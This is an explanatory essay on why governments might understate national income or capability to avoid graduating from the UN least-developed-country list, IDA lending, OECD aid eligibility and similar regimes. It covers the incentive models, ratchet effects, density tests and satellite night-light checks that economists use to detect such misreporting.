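# Why states understate their development or capability to avoid graduating to heavier obligations

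## What does it mean for a state to graduate, and what does it lose?

Many treaties, trade rules and aid funds give poorer or less capable states easier terms, such as cheap loans, duty-free exports or extra years to meet an obligation. These terms usually end once a state develops past a set threshold, which officials call graduation. Bangladesh, for example, met all three criteria for leaving the United Nations list of least developed countries (LDCs), which are low-income states with severe structural handicaps. According to the United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status*, its government asked for more time on 18 February 2026, nine months before its exit date. In October, the General Assembly granted three more years.

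Bangladesh met all three criteria for graduation by wide margins. *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation* (2026), an account of the UN experts' assessment by the consultancy LightCastle Partners, gives its income per head as $2,921, against a threshold of $1,346. Bangladesh scored 79.4 on an index of health and education, where the minimum is 66, and 23.7 on an index of vulnerability, where the maximum is 32.

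A state has favourable status while it belongs to a category with lighter duties or special benefits. Graduation is its move to a category with heavier duties or fewer benefits. A threshold is the value of an indicator, such as income per head, at which the state becomes due to graduate. Since the benefits depend on the indicator, a government that values them has a reason to prefer a low reading, or a slow graduation process if the reading is high. The same reasoning could apply to capability. A treaty on artificial intelligence might put heavier duties on states with more computing power, though no such treaty was in force as of December 2026.

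### How five regimes classify states

Besides the LDC list, four regimes show how much the rules vary. The International Development Association (IDA) is the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poorer states. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a list of places where its members' spending counts as official aid. The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives developing countries special and differential treatment, meaning longer deadlines, exemptions or better access. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and gave developing countries later deadlines.

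| Regime | Indicator and threshold | Who supplies the data | Who decides | Years past the threshold | What the state loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDC list | Two of three: income per head of $1,306 or more; human assets index of 66 or more; vulnerability index of 32 or less (2024 review) | National statistical offices for income; mainly UN bodies for the indices | UN expert committee recommends; Economic and Social Council endorses; General Assembly sets the date | Two consecutive reviews, three years apart | Trade preferences and other LDC support, often in stages |
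| IDA | Income per head above $1,325 (year to June 2026), plus creditworthiness | National statistical offices; World Bank converts to dollars | World Bank | No set number for exit | Grants and cheap loans |
| OECD aid list | Income per head above the World Bank's high-income line ($14,375 from July 2026) | As for IDA | OECD donors' committee | Three consecutive years | Eligibility for official development assistance |
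| WTO | None; members declare themselves developing | None required | The member itself, though others may object | Not applicable | Special and differential treatment |
| Montreal Protocol | For developing countries, yearly use of the main controlled chemicals of 0.3 kg per head or more (a test that ran until 1999) | The state itself | The parties to the treaty | No multi-year rule | A ten-year delay in its duties, and funding for compliance |

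The LDC procedure is the most elaborate. The Committee for Development Policy (CDP), a UN expert committee, reviews the list every three years. According to the United Nations' *Implementation, effectiveness and added value of smooth transition measures and graduation support* (2024), a country normally leaves the list three years after meeting the criteria for the second time, and the years after the General Assembly's decision form the preparatory period. A country can also qualify on income alone if the committee thinks the level will last. This used to require twice the income threshold, but since 2023 it has required three times the threshold, or $3,918 on the 2024 figures.

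Getting onto the list is harder than staying on it. To join, a country must meet all three criteria and agree to the label, according to the United Nations' *Least Developed Countries Category*, and the income threshold for entry is lower than the one for exit ($1,088 against $1,306 in 2024). The gap keeps a country whose income fluctuates around a single threshold from repeatedly joining and leaving. Removal from the list does not require the country's consent, although the CDP consults its government.

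The two-of-three rule limits when understating income could help a state avoid graduation. Nepal, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda all met the graduation criteria in 2024 without reaching the income threshold, so understating income would have gained them nothing. Bangladesh would have to miss two thresholds to fail. A lower income figure could keep a country such as Senegal or Solomon Islands from meeting the criteria, because each passed on income and human assets but not on vulnerability.

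Timing matters too, because a country that fails a review can fall out of the process, as Timor-Leste and Zambia did in 2024. Angola will start again from the first stage when it next meets the criteria. Its government had cited a sharp drop in oil prices, according to Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms*.

IDA's income cut-off is less strict, because crossing it does not end access at once, though aid tends to fall afterwards. The Center for Global Development found that more than half of IDA-eligible countries are already above the cut-off. They remain eligible because the World Bank does not consider them creditworthy enough to rely on its ordinary lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development.

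Donors can postpone an exit from the OECD's list of aid recipients if they all agree. Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, had been above the high-income line for more than three years and was due to leave the list in 2026. Britain lobbied successfully for a pause, as Euan Ritchie and Charles Kenny recount in the Center for Global Development's *Any Change to ODA Eligibility Should Lower the Graduation Criteria*.

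### Income per head and the Atlas method

Three of the five regimes use gross national income (GNI) per capita, which is the income a country's residents earn in a year, at home or abroad, divided by the population. Gross domestic product, the more familiar measure, counts production inside the country's borders, regardless of who receives the income.

National statistical offices compile GNI in local currency. Comparing countries requires a common currency, and a single year's exchange rate would let a sudden devaluation make a country look much poorer. The World Bank's Atlas method softens such swings by averaging three years of exchange rates. It first adjusts the two older rates for the difference between inflation at home and abroad. In outline:

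Atlas rate = (adjusted rate from two years ago + adjusted rate from last year + this year's rate) ÷ 3

GNI per capita in dollars = GNI in local currency ÷ population ÷ Atlas rate

An invented country has a GNI of 150,000 crowns per head. A dollar buys 100 crowns for two years and 130 in the third. Leaving inflation aside, the Atlas rate for the third year is the three-year average of 110, which gives an income per head of $1,364. The country therefore stays above a fixed threshold of $1,325, although the third year's exchange rate alone would give $1,154. If the exchange rate and income in crowns hold steady for another year, the average rises to 120 and income per head falls to $1,250, below the threshold.

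The LDC list adds a second layer of smoothing. According to the UN Committee for Development Policy (2023), the income criterion for the 2024 review was a three-year average of GNI per capita, with each year converted at rates based on the Atlas method. The review covered 2020 to 2022, so exchange rates from as far back as 2018 affected the result. One bad year, real or invented, changes this average much less than it would change a single-year figure.

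The World Bank also raises its income thresholds to keep pace with inflation, according to its *FY27 Updated Country Income Classification* (2026), so a country with flat dollar income falls relative to them. The high-income threshold was $13,935 a head for the year to June 2026. From July 2026 it is $14,375, according to a summary by Shankar IAS Parliament (2026), an Indian exam-preparation site, and the low-income ceiling rose from $1,135 to $1,175. The Bank updates IDA's cut-off every year in a similar way. The CDP bases its own income thresholds on the Bank's low-income line, and it reviewed the LDC criteria in February 2026 to prepare for the next full review in 2027, IISD (2026) reported.

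The Bank relies on national accounts, which can be badly wrong even when no one is lying, and averaging does not correct these errors. The World Bank (2026) noted that one economy in its July 2026 classification was 10% larger than earlier estimates had shown. An error of that size could decide the category of a country close to a threshold.

Governments have less room to influence the other LDC indicators. The *Country profile* of Bangladesh by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) takes its child mortality figure from a UN inter-agency group, its remoteness figure from the CDP's secretariat, and the share of people living in low coastal areas from CIESIN, a research centre at Columbia University. Some inputs, such as school completion, still begin with national surveys and ministries, but a finance ministry that wanted a worse vulnerability score could not change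 the country's distance from world markets.

### What a state gives up

For Bangladesh the main worry is exports. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) notes that Bangladesh, as an LDC, sells to the European market free of duties and quotas, and would lose this benefit on graduating. The EU keeps the access open for three years after graduation. The scheme Bangladesh hopes to join after that covers only 66% of tariff lines and requires more of each product's value to come from Bangladesh. It also has safeguards that could shut out clothing, the country's main export. LightCastle Partners cite modelling by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which projects that exports would fall by 28% if Bangladesh drops to the EU's standard scheme and by 32% if it loses preferences altogether.

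LDCs have had special latitude under WTO rules on subsidies, intellectual property and agriculture, so a graduating state also has to change its laws to meet obligations that did not bind it before.

How much graduation hurts a country depends on how much it used its benefits. The United States offers no LDC preferences, so Bangladesh's exporters have none to lose there. Japan signed an agreement in February 2026 that gives duty-free entry to roughly 97% of Bangladesh's export basket, which replaces much of what graduation would take away in that market.

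A state can also continue to receive substantial official finance after it leaves the OECD list. Barbados is no longer eligible for official development assistance, yet in 2025 the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank committed $587 million to it, about 7% of its GDP. The Center for Global Development calculates that the median eligible country received official finance worth 5% of GDP in 2024. The finance for Barbados came on harder terms than aid, but at below-market rates.

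### Four responses to an approaching threshold

A government that sees a threshold coming can understate, which means reporting or displaying less development or capability than the state has. It might publish an income figure below the true one, leave some output out of the national accounts, or conceal a facility that it ought to declare. Understatement is the only one of the four responses that is deception, and it requires intent. A statistical office that can't afford a new survey may publish a figure that is too low without trying to deceive anyone.

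A state can also hold back its real growth or exports, so that the indicator is low but accurate. For example, EU safeguards can apply to a product once a country supplies more than 6% of the EU's imports, so an exporting country could keep its shipments under that share. Its customs data would be accurate, but it would lose sales. From outside, this can be hard to tell from false reporting, because both produce a figure just on the favourable side of a threshold, though an audit would expose a false report.

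Governments can argue about the rule or its timing, as Bangladesh did. An open request for more time is not understatement. Small island states often argue more broadly that income per head misses their exposure to storms and distant markets. Kiribati, in the Pacific, met the graduation criteria at five of six reviews from 2003 to 2018, while its vulnerability score was 73.7 against the graduation ceiling of 32, according to Devpolicy Blog's *LDC graduation and the Pacific* (2019).

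Ritchie and Kenny doubt that adding vulnerability to the OECD's test would help, because the popular vulnerability indices rank some countries more than 100 places apart. They would rather adjust income for local prices. At an equivalent threshold, that change would put Barbados, Nauru, Seychelles, Antigua and Barbuda, and Costa Rica back on the aid list and take Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Malaysia off it. Governments in both groups have an obvious interest in which test is used, though their arguments may still be sound.

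Finally, a state can accept graduation and prepare for it. Bhutan left the LDC list in December 2023 after a process of eight years and nine months, the fastest since Botswana's in 1994. In the 2024 review, all seven countries that had graduated still met the graduation criteria.

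## When does it pay a state to look weaker than it is?

A government close to a threshold can compare what the lighter tier is worth with what a false figure might cost. Economists usually treat such a choice as a comparison of expected values, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Let B be the value of one more year in the lower tier, p the chance that someone detects the false figure, F the penalty for a state that gets caught, and c the cost of misreporting, such as the work of keeping two sets of accounts. If detection also ends that year's benefit, understating pays when

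(1 − p)B − pF − c > 0

Suppose B is 100, F is 300 and c is 10, in millions of dollars. The left side comes to 90 − 400p, so understating pays only if the chance of detection is below 22.5%. In general, the break-even chance is (B − c) ÷ (B + F). Doubling the penalty to 600 lowers it to about 13%, while doubling the benefit to 200 raises it to 38%. Besides a fine, the penalty can include having to repay aid and losing lenders' trust in the government's other statistics.

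This formula assumes that the false figure keeps the state in the lower tier, which is doubtful under rules such as the LDC list's two-of-three test and three-year income average. If the figure has only an even chance of doing so, the expected benefit halves to 50 and the break-even chance of detection falls to about 11%.

The temptation to understate should be strongest among countries just above a threshold, because both c and p rise with the distance to it. A country 2% above the threshold could get below it with a small adjustment that looks like ordinary statistical error. Bangladesh would have had to hide more than half of its income.

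### The option of asking openly

A state that wants to stay in the lower tier can also ask for more time. If an appeal costs 5 and succeeds with a probability of 0.8, it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 5, or 75. Misreporting is worth 70 if the chance of detection is 5%, so the state does better to appeal. At 2%, misreporting is worth 82 and is the better option. The two are equally good at 3.75%.

The possibility of an appeal therefore shrinks the range in which lying is the best choice, from any detection chance below 22.5% to any below 3.75%. The effect depends on how likely appeals are to succeed:

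| Chance that an appeal succeeds | Value of appealing | Lying is the best choice if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal possible | 0 | 22.5% |
| 30% | 25 | 16.25% |
| 50% | 45 | 11.25% |
| 80% | 75 | 3.75% |
| 95% | 90 | Never the best choice |

When states can easily appeal against graduation, they do that instead of deceiving inspectors, even if inspectors get no better at detecting deception. Some states will keep benefits they no longer need, but everyone can see which ones.

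A government could also appeal first and lie only if refused. At a 2% chance of detection, this would be worth about 91, more than either option alone. But a government that openly asks for more time usually concedes that the state has met the criteria. A sudden fall in reported income after a refusal would attract attention, and if the chance of detection rose above 22.5% as a result, lying would no longer be worth anything as a fallback.

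### The value of looking strong

So far the model treats a weak appearance as free. In practice lenders and investors read the same national accounts as aid donors, and a government may want its voters and neighbours to see a growing economy. Let S be the credit, investment and prestige that a state gives up by looking poorer. Understating then pays only when

(1 − p)B − pF − c − S > 0

If S is 30, the break-even chance of detection drops from 22.5% to 15%. If S is 90 or more, a state gains nothing by understating, even if nobody would find out. A state with little to gain from the lower tier and much to gain from investors may even prefer to exaggerate.

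An appeal avoids most of this cost, because a government can ask for more time and still publish its growth figures. In the example, when S is 30, misreporting is worth at most 60 and the appeal is worth 75.

IDA eligibility depends on creditworthiness as well as income. China left IDA while its income was still below the threshold, because the World Bank judged that it could borrow elsewhere. The Bank judged that Bolivia could not, so Bolivia stayed for many years after crossing the threshold. A government that looks like a safe borrower may therefore gain commercial credit but lose IDA's cheap loans. The Bank keeps its creditworthiness assessments highly confidential, which makes it hard for a government to aim for a particular result.

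### How much aid is at stake

The best estimates of B are for IDA, which has used its current type of income threshold since 1987. In *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (2016), Galiani, Knack and colleagues studied 35 countries that rose above the threshold between 1987 and 2010. They grouped the years into three-year periods to match IDA's funding cycle and estimated how each country's aid changed after it first crossed the threshold. They controlled for the country's income and population and for changes that affected all countries in the same period.

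After countries crossed IDA's income threshold, total aid as a share of GNI fell by 59% on average. IDA's own aid fell by 92%, and most other donors made large cuts too. The same test with an invented threshold at half the real level found no significant drop, which suggests the fall in aid was due to crossing the real threshold and not just to rising income. Aid averaged about 9% of GNI at the crossing, so a 59% fall would be worth about 5% of national income.

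The 59% figure is a statistical estimate of the effect of crossing. Average aid fell much less in the raw data, from 8.5% of GNI in the periods up to and including the crossing to 7.4% afterwards. The economists adjusted for differences between countries and years because aid levels varied widely among them, but the difference between the two results shows how much the estimate depends on that adjustment.

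Losing aid may also slow the economy. Galiani and colleagues estimated that raising aid by one percentage point of GNI increases annual growth per head by about 0.35 percentage points. Economists still disagree about whether aid causes growth, so slower growth is less certain than the loss of the aid itself.

Three of the same economists reached a smaller figure in a related study, *Interactions among donors' aid allocations* (Knack, Xu and Zou, 2014). The study found that government donors cut their aid significantly after a country crosses IDA's threshold, and that they respond to the threshold itself rather than to how much IDA pays out. In an earlier version, total aid was about 27% higher for a country below the threshold than for the same country above it, other things being equal, which means aid is roughly a fifth lower above the threshold.

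The two estimates differ partly because the fifth refers to aid in dollars and the 59% to aid as a share of GNI, which also falls when the economy grows. Suppose a country with a GNI of $1 billion receives $100 million in aid, or 10%. If its aid falls by a fifth to $80 million while its GNI rises to $1.5 billion, the share drops to 5.3%, a fall of almost half. Both studies adjust for income, but the study of dollar amounts uses GNI per head in current dollars, while Galiani and colleagues use real GDP per head. Their measure can therefore still fall when local prices or the exchange rate raise the dollar value of GNI.

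The samples also differ. The smaller estimate covers 93 countries and treats crossings in both directions alike, but about a third were by countries that had become poorer relative to the threshold. IDA has often been reluctant to readmit such countries, so their aid may rise by less than aid falls for countries that cross upward. Averaging the two changes would make the threshold's effect look smaller. The same sample also includes some brief crossings, which gave donors little time to react.

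The fall in aid in dollars matters more to a finance ministry planning its budget. The fall relative to GNI better measures how much the economy's dependence on aid declines, though some of that decline comes from growth.

A government may also underestimate how much aid it could lose. Knack and colleagues pointed out that officials who expect cuts from IDA alone, which supplies only about a tenth of all aid, will see a much weaker reason to understate. Among individual donors, Japan and Italy gave much less to countries above the threshold, while Germany gave significantly more, perhaps to make up for cuts by others. American aid showed no clear link to the threshold. Two countries with the same income could therefore face very different losses, depending on who their donors are.

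Governments that depend on aid also have more at stake. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) argue in *Does it pay to be poor?* that these governments in particular may prefer figures that place them in a poorer group.

A country that crosses the threshold usually keeps its benefits for some years. IDA tends to reduce its lending only after a country has spent three consecutive years above the threshold, and World Bank projections have assumed that new loans end five years after a country crosses it. A government that reports a false figure today is therefore protecting money it would otherwise lose some years from now. A minister who expects to leave office before then has less reason to risk falsifying the figure.

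### Sudden and gradual losses

The temptation to understate also depends on how abruptly the benefit ends. Economists call a sudden loss at a threshold a notch. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes a notch from a kink, where only the rate of gain or loss changes at the threshold.

Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives an example from American tax law. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim a tax credit worth 50% of up to $2,000 in retirement savings. At $30,001 the rate dropped to 20%, so one more dollar of income could cost the couple $600. Another American tax credit, for first-time home buyers, originally had a sharp income cutoff, but Congress replaced the cutoff with a gradual reduction when it extended the credit in 2010.

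The same contrast applies to states. Suppose a regime sets its threshold at an income of $1,000 per head, and being in the lower tier is worth 100 to a state. Under a notch, a state above the threshold loses all 100. Under a gradual rule, the benefit shrinks by 0.5 for each dollar above the threshold and reaches zero at $1,200. The table shows what a state would gain by reporting exactly $1,000, before any costs or penalties.

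| True income per head | Income it must hide | Gain under a notch | Gain under a gradual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,010 | $10 | 100 | 5 |
| $1,050 | $50 | 100 | 25 |
| $1,100 | $100 | 100 | 50 |
| $1,200 | $200 | 100 | 100 |

If misreporting costs 10, the state at $1,010 has a strong reason to lie under the notch and none under the gradual rule. Under the gradual rule, a state at $1,200 could still gain 100, but only with a much larger and riskier lie. States between $1,000 and $1,200 can also gain a little by hiding part of their income, even if the income they report stays above the threshold.

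Where crossing an income line ends eligibility for aid, a state can also lose money by making its statistics more accurate. The Center for Global Development estimates that better GDP data would lift Morocco, the Philippines and Bhutan, among others, over the World Bank's upper-middle-income line. They would then lose their automatic eligibility for money from the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. A government in that position could put off updating its national accounts.

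There is good evidence that people respond to notches. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, studied taxpayers in Pakistan, where the tax bill jumped at certain incomes. Unusually many people had incomes just below these points, and unusually few just above them. But according to the conference version of the paper, *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, many others stayed just above a notch, even though a slightly lower income would have left them with more money after tax. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, obstacles that keep people from making the choice that would benefit them most.

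Governments that want to understate their country's income face obstacles, such as slow surveys and outside advisers who check the accounts. They also cannot know exactly how much income to hide, because the World Bank changes the IDA threshold every year. A lack of countries just above a threshold would suggest that some governments were understating income, but an ordinary spread of incomes would not prove that they had no incentive to do so.

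IDA's rule falls between the two types. It has a single threshold, and the estimated drop in aid remains when the economists allow for a more complicated relationship between income and aid. But the cuts usually start years after a country crosses the threshold, and loan terms harden in steps. Knack and colleagues recommended an even more gradual exit. They noted that officials may have an incentive to understate income near the threshold, but they found no sign of this in their own test.

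### The ratchet effect

Economists studied a related problem in centrally planned economies such as the Soviet Union. Planners often based a factory's next target partly on its latest output. A manager who did well this year would get a harder target next year, so managers could benefit from holding back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled this as a trade-off between rewards now and more ambitious targets later.

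Suppose a factory has a target of 100 units but could make 120 and earn a one-off bonus of 10, net of the cost of the extra work. If it does, the planner permanently raises the target to 120, and meeting it costs the factory 6 a year in extra work that earns no bonus. After two years that cost reaches 12, which is more than the bonus. The manager does better to make 100 units and hide the spare capacity.

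Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, explained why planners struggle to avoid this problem. In their model, a factory is either productive or unproductive, and only the factory knows which. The planner offers a pay scheme, observes a year's output and then offers a new scheme. A scheme generous enough to keep an unproductive factory working lets a productive one make a profit. The more likely the planner thinks the factory is to be unproductive, the larger this profit becomes. A productive factory therefore has a reason to produce less in the first year and pass for an unproductive one.

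The planner could solve much of this by promising not to use the first year's results against the factory, but the promise is hard to believe because the planner will want to tighten the scheme once it knows what the factory can do. To get a productive factory to reveal itself, the planner may then have to pay more in the first year than would otherwise make sense. Freixas and colleagues expected some form of the effect in any long relationship, including taxation, where one side learns about the other's abilities.

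When obligations depend on graduation, a state's success today can bring heavier duties tomorrow. If a regime has no fixed rule and negotiates new duties after seeing what each state can do, a state would have reason to worry about every sign of strength, because it could not know which one would lead to a new demand. A published threshold limits that worry. A country well below the income threshold for the International Development Association (IDA) can grow for years without losing its eligibility on income grounds, so its main incentive to look weaker comes near the threshold, where further growth could end that eligibility.

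The factory in these models also holds back real output, and most governments would lose a lot by doing the same to keep aid. The ratchet effect explains why a state might want to seem less capable, but not whether it would do so by slowing its real growth or by publishing a false figure.

Competition can weaken the effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more work or cutting pay. Workers held back substantially when they had no other employer available, but the effect almost disappeared once firms and workers could compete in a labour market. Competition for investment may affect states similarly, since a country that shows its strength can attract money from elsewhere. But an LDC has no alternative list to join, and few lenders offer terms as good as IDA's. The experiments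 suggest that ratchet effects should be weakest in states with good access to private capital, which are also the states for which S is high.

Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) examined in *The Ratchet Effect* whether the effect also weakens senior managers' incentives, and warned that earlier tests for it can mislead. Applying the idea to governments is harder still, because a state is not a single actor with one set of interests.

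A factory manager both decides how much the factory makes and receives the bonus, but in a state the people who would gain from a lower figure are often not the ones who produce it. The finance ministry may want cheap loans while the president wants to announce record growth before an election. Clothing exporters may have the most to lose from graduation, but they don't compile the national accounts. The statisticians who compile them may care more about their professional reputation than about the aid budget, and would bear much of the blame if a false figure were discovered. A minister who wants a lower number needs their help or their silence, and each extra person who knows about the lie makes it more likely to be discovered.

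## Do governments report lower incomes to keep cheap loans and aid?

Governments that understate their country's income don't admit it, so economists look for evidence in the published figures. Most of this research concerns IDA's income threshold, where a country can lose aid from many donors at once. If governments often lowered their figures to stay eligible, reported incomes would cluster just below the threshold, as taxpayers' reported incomes did below tax thresholds in Pakistan. Economists usually check for this clustering with a density test.

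### How a density test works

A country with an income of $990 per head has much the same economy as one with $1,010. If the threshold is $1,000 and every government reports accurately, about as many countries should fall just below it as just above.

Suppose economists collect 180 yearly income figures, all within $200 of the threshold. The threshold changes every year, so they subtract that year's threshold from each figure to make the years comparable. They sort the differences into $50 bins, with the threshold at the boundary between two bins. The table gives three invented results.

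| Distance from the threshold | All figures accurate | Eight governments shave off a little | Eight governments hide varying amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150–200 below | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| $100–150 below | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| $50–100 below | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| $0–50 below | 23 | 31 | 25 |
| $0–50 above | 22 | 14 | 20 |
| $50–100 above | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| $100–150 above | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| $150–200 above | 19 | 19 | 17 |

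When all the figures are accurate, the number in each bin falls gradually from 26 to 19, with no break at the threshold. When eight governments slightly underreport their incomes, their figures move from the bin just above the threshold to the bin just below it, leaving 14 figures above and 31 below. If each figure were equally likely to land in either bin, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time.

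A full density test uses more than the two bins nearest the threshold. In the version the economist Justin McCrary proposed in 2008, a researcher fits one smooth curve to the figures below the threshold and another to those above it, extends both to the threshold, and measures the gap between them. The researcher then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

The test can easily miss governments that understate their income by varying amounts. In the last column of the table, two governments from each bin above the threshold understate their income, and their false figures spread evenly over the bins below. Eight figures are still false, but the two bins nearest the threshold now hold 25 and 20. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time.

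Small samples cause a similar problem. With a third as many figures, the pile-up of 31 against 14 would be about 10 against 5, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 30% of the time. Few countries are near an income threshold in any one year, so researchers have to combine decades of data.

IDA's threshold also changes, so governments trying to stay below it have to guess where it will be. It rose from $580 in 1987 to $1,175 in 2010. According to Galiani and colleagues, the World Bank adjusts it with a weighted index of prices in the United States, Japan, Britain and the euro area, and it fell slightly for several years between 1998 and 2002. A cautious finance ministry would aim for a figure well below its best guess of next year's threshold. If several ministries did so with different safety margins, their figures would spread out instead of clustering at the threshold.

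A cluster of countries just below the income cutoff would not prove that any government had lied, because governments that held back their real growth or delayed updating their national accounts would also add to it.

### What the test found at IDA's threshold

Knack and colleagues ran a density test on IDA's threshold and found no evidence of a pile-up. The 2013 version of their study covers every country that was eligible for IDA at any time between 1987 and 2010. It treats each country's income in each year as a separate observation, which gives 1,895 country-years from 95 countries. The economists estimated the density curves from observations within about $100 of each point, giving the nearest ones the most weight.

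The estimated density was 0.00012 lower just above the threshold than just below it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time (p = 0.144), and economists usually want that figure below 5% before they treat a result as real. The result barely changed when Knack and colleagues used a wider or narrower range of incomes.

The direction of the gap is less clear. Knack and colleagues described it as the opposite of what understatement would cause. But if the minus sign means there are fewer countries just above the threshold than just below it, that is what understatement would cause. Either the sign or the description appears to be a mistake, so the direction can't count as evidence against manipulation.

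The gap is also larger than it looks, because density here is the share of all observations that falls within each dollar of income. If the minus sign is correct, a gap of 0.00012 means about 23 fewer country-years in the $100 above the threshold than in the $100 below it. The p-value implies a 95% margin of error from about 53 fewer to 8 more, a range that is consistent with anything from no understatement to quite a lot. If the minus sign is an error, the range runs from 8 fewer to 53 more, which leaves much less room for understatement.

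The sample also includes many countries that had no reason to understate their incomes. IDA exempts small island economies from the income cut-off, so Kiribati, Samoa and Solomon Islands remained eligible when they crossed it. China had already left IDA when it crossed in 2000. Some other countries received nothing from IDA because they were behind on their repayments or for political reasons. Including all these countries makes it harder to detect any understatement by the rest.

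The study's 1,895 country-years are not 1,895 separate decisions, because a country's income is usually close to what it was the year before. More than half of the countries stayed on one side of the threshold throughout, while Bolivia crossed it four times, in 1991, 1997, 2004 and 2005. A handful of countries that spent years near the threshold therefore have a large influence on the result.

IDA usually waits for three consecutive years above the threshold, and this may also affect which year a government would want to falsify. Suppose a country's true income is 3%, 6% and then 9% above the threshold. Its government could break the run by falsifying only the third year. The false figure would add to the number of reported incomes just below the threshold but would leave no gap just above it, because the true figure was 9% above.

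Knack and colleagues also ran the test because they wanted to use the threshold to measure how aid affects growth, as they later did with Galiani. That method works only if governments can't choose which side of the threshold their countries land on, so a clear pile-up would have cast doubt on it.

### Early figures and later revisions

Statistical offices often revise their national accounts for years after first publishing them. The Bank decides who is eligible using the figures available at the time, but economists who later study those decisions usually download the latest version. A falsely low income figure could therefore have kept a country eligible and since been revised out of the data.

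For example, a government might report an income of $990 per head when the threshold is $1,000, and the Bank treats the country as eligible. Two years later, the statistical office revises the figure to $1,030. An economist who downloads the data later will see $1,030 and no sign that the government first reported $990.

Kerner and colleagues looked for such figures in the printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas*, whose estimates had been revised much less. They examined how incomes were distributed around the IDA threshold in these early figures and in the revised ones that anyone can download from the Bank. They also separated countries that depended heavily on aid from those that did not.

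Kerner and colleagues found a pattern consistent with understatement in the early figures, but only among aid-dependent countries. They found no such pattern in the revised data and concluded that revisions had largely, and perhaps entirely, removed any bias in the early figures.

The comparison with less dependent countries makes the finding more convincing, because a pattern caused by how the Bank rounds or converts incomes should appear in both groups. Poor statistics alone don't explain it well either. Aid-dependent countries may have weaker statistical offices, but ordinary errors would scatter incomes on both sides of the threshold and blur a pile-up.

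The result is still fragile because it was somewhat sensitive to the removal of individual countries, although it held up when Kerner and colleagues changed their statistical model. Few aid-dependent countries are near the threshold at any time, and each may stay there for several years. If one or two countries account for much of the pattern, it could reflect their particular circumstances rather than a common practice.

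An early figure in an international publication may also not be the government's own. Jerven, one of the same economists, traced in *Discrepancies* how growth figures pass from national statistical offices to international databases, which he treats as secondary sources. The Bank's staff may make their own estimate when a country's data arrive late, so a low early figure could come from their caution rather than from a finance ministry that wanted aid.

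Two choices by Knack and colleagues help explain why the two density studies differ. They took their incomes from the Bank's downloadable database, where neither team found anything suspicious. They also pooled all IDA countries, while the suspicious pattern appeared only among those that depended on aid.

An invented example shows how much the grouping matters. Suppose accurate reporting would put 100 country-years just below the threshold and 100 just above it, with 20 on each side from aid-dependent countries. Those countries then report incomes just below the threshold in 10 of the 20 country-years when their true incomes are just above it.

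| Group | Just below | Just above | How often chance would produce a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 110 | 90 | About 18% of the time |
| Aid-dependent countries | 30 | 10 | Well under 1% of the time |

A test of the aid-dependent countries alone would easily detect the understatement, but a test of all the countries together would miss it, even though half of the aid-dependent figures just above the threshold had moved.

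Galiani and colleagues, who used the same database, describe most revisions to it as minor. But even a minor revision can move a country across a nearby threshold. A 3% increase, for example, raises a reported income of $990 to above $1,000.

Revised data can therefore show no manipulation even if some governments once gained from false figures. A government might have gained very little, though, if its statistical office corrected the figure during IDA's three-year wait.

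### Night lights as an outside check

A density test uses only the figures that governments report, so it can't show which of them are false. Satellites provide an independent measure. Towns, factories and roads give off more light at night as an economy grows, which governments would find very hard to fake.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared night lights with official GDP figures. Brightness doesn't translate directly into dollars, because countries differ in how they use light. Martinez therefore measured how much reported GDP rises when a country's lights grow by a given amount, and whether the answer depends on how democratic the country is. In outline, the model is:

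log GDP = a + b × log lights + c × autocracy + d × (log lights × autocracy) + country effects + year effects

The country effects remove lasting differences between countries, such as a habit of lighting motorways. The year effects remove changes that affect every country at once, such as a new satellite. In a country that scores zero for autocracy, b is the percentage rise in reported GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light. Each additional point on the autocracy scale increases that percentage by d. If 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies but 4% more in autocracies, d is positive.

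Martinez found that d is positive and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, explains that an autocracy with true growth of 2% would report 2.7%. Over 20 years, the economy would grow by 49%, while the official figures would show growth of 70%. The main estimates cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. An April 2018 draft by Martinez, which covered 179 countries and used data up to 2008, gave a lower range of 15% to 30% for the most autocratic regimes.

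Several details point to manipulation. In the draft, the difference between autocracies and democracies appears in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on information from the government. It does not appear in exports or imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys can check. Martinez said in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that outsiders can verify. The difference is also larger when growth is low and in the year before an election.

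Officials in an autocracy may also be afraid to publish disappointing figures. Martinez notes that the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census after it produced an unwelcome result. In a democracy, journalists, opposition politicians and courts can challenge a government's statistics.

The method assumes that, without manipulation, the link between light and GDP would not vary systematically with how democratic a country is. Martinez tested other explanations, including differences in urbanisation, access to electricity, the mix of industries and the quality of statistical offices, and found that none of them accounted for the result.

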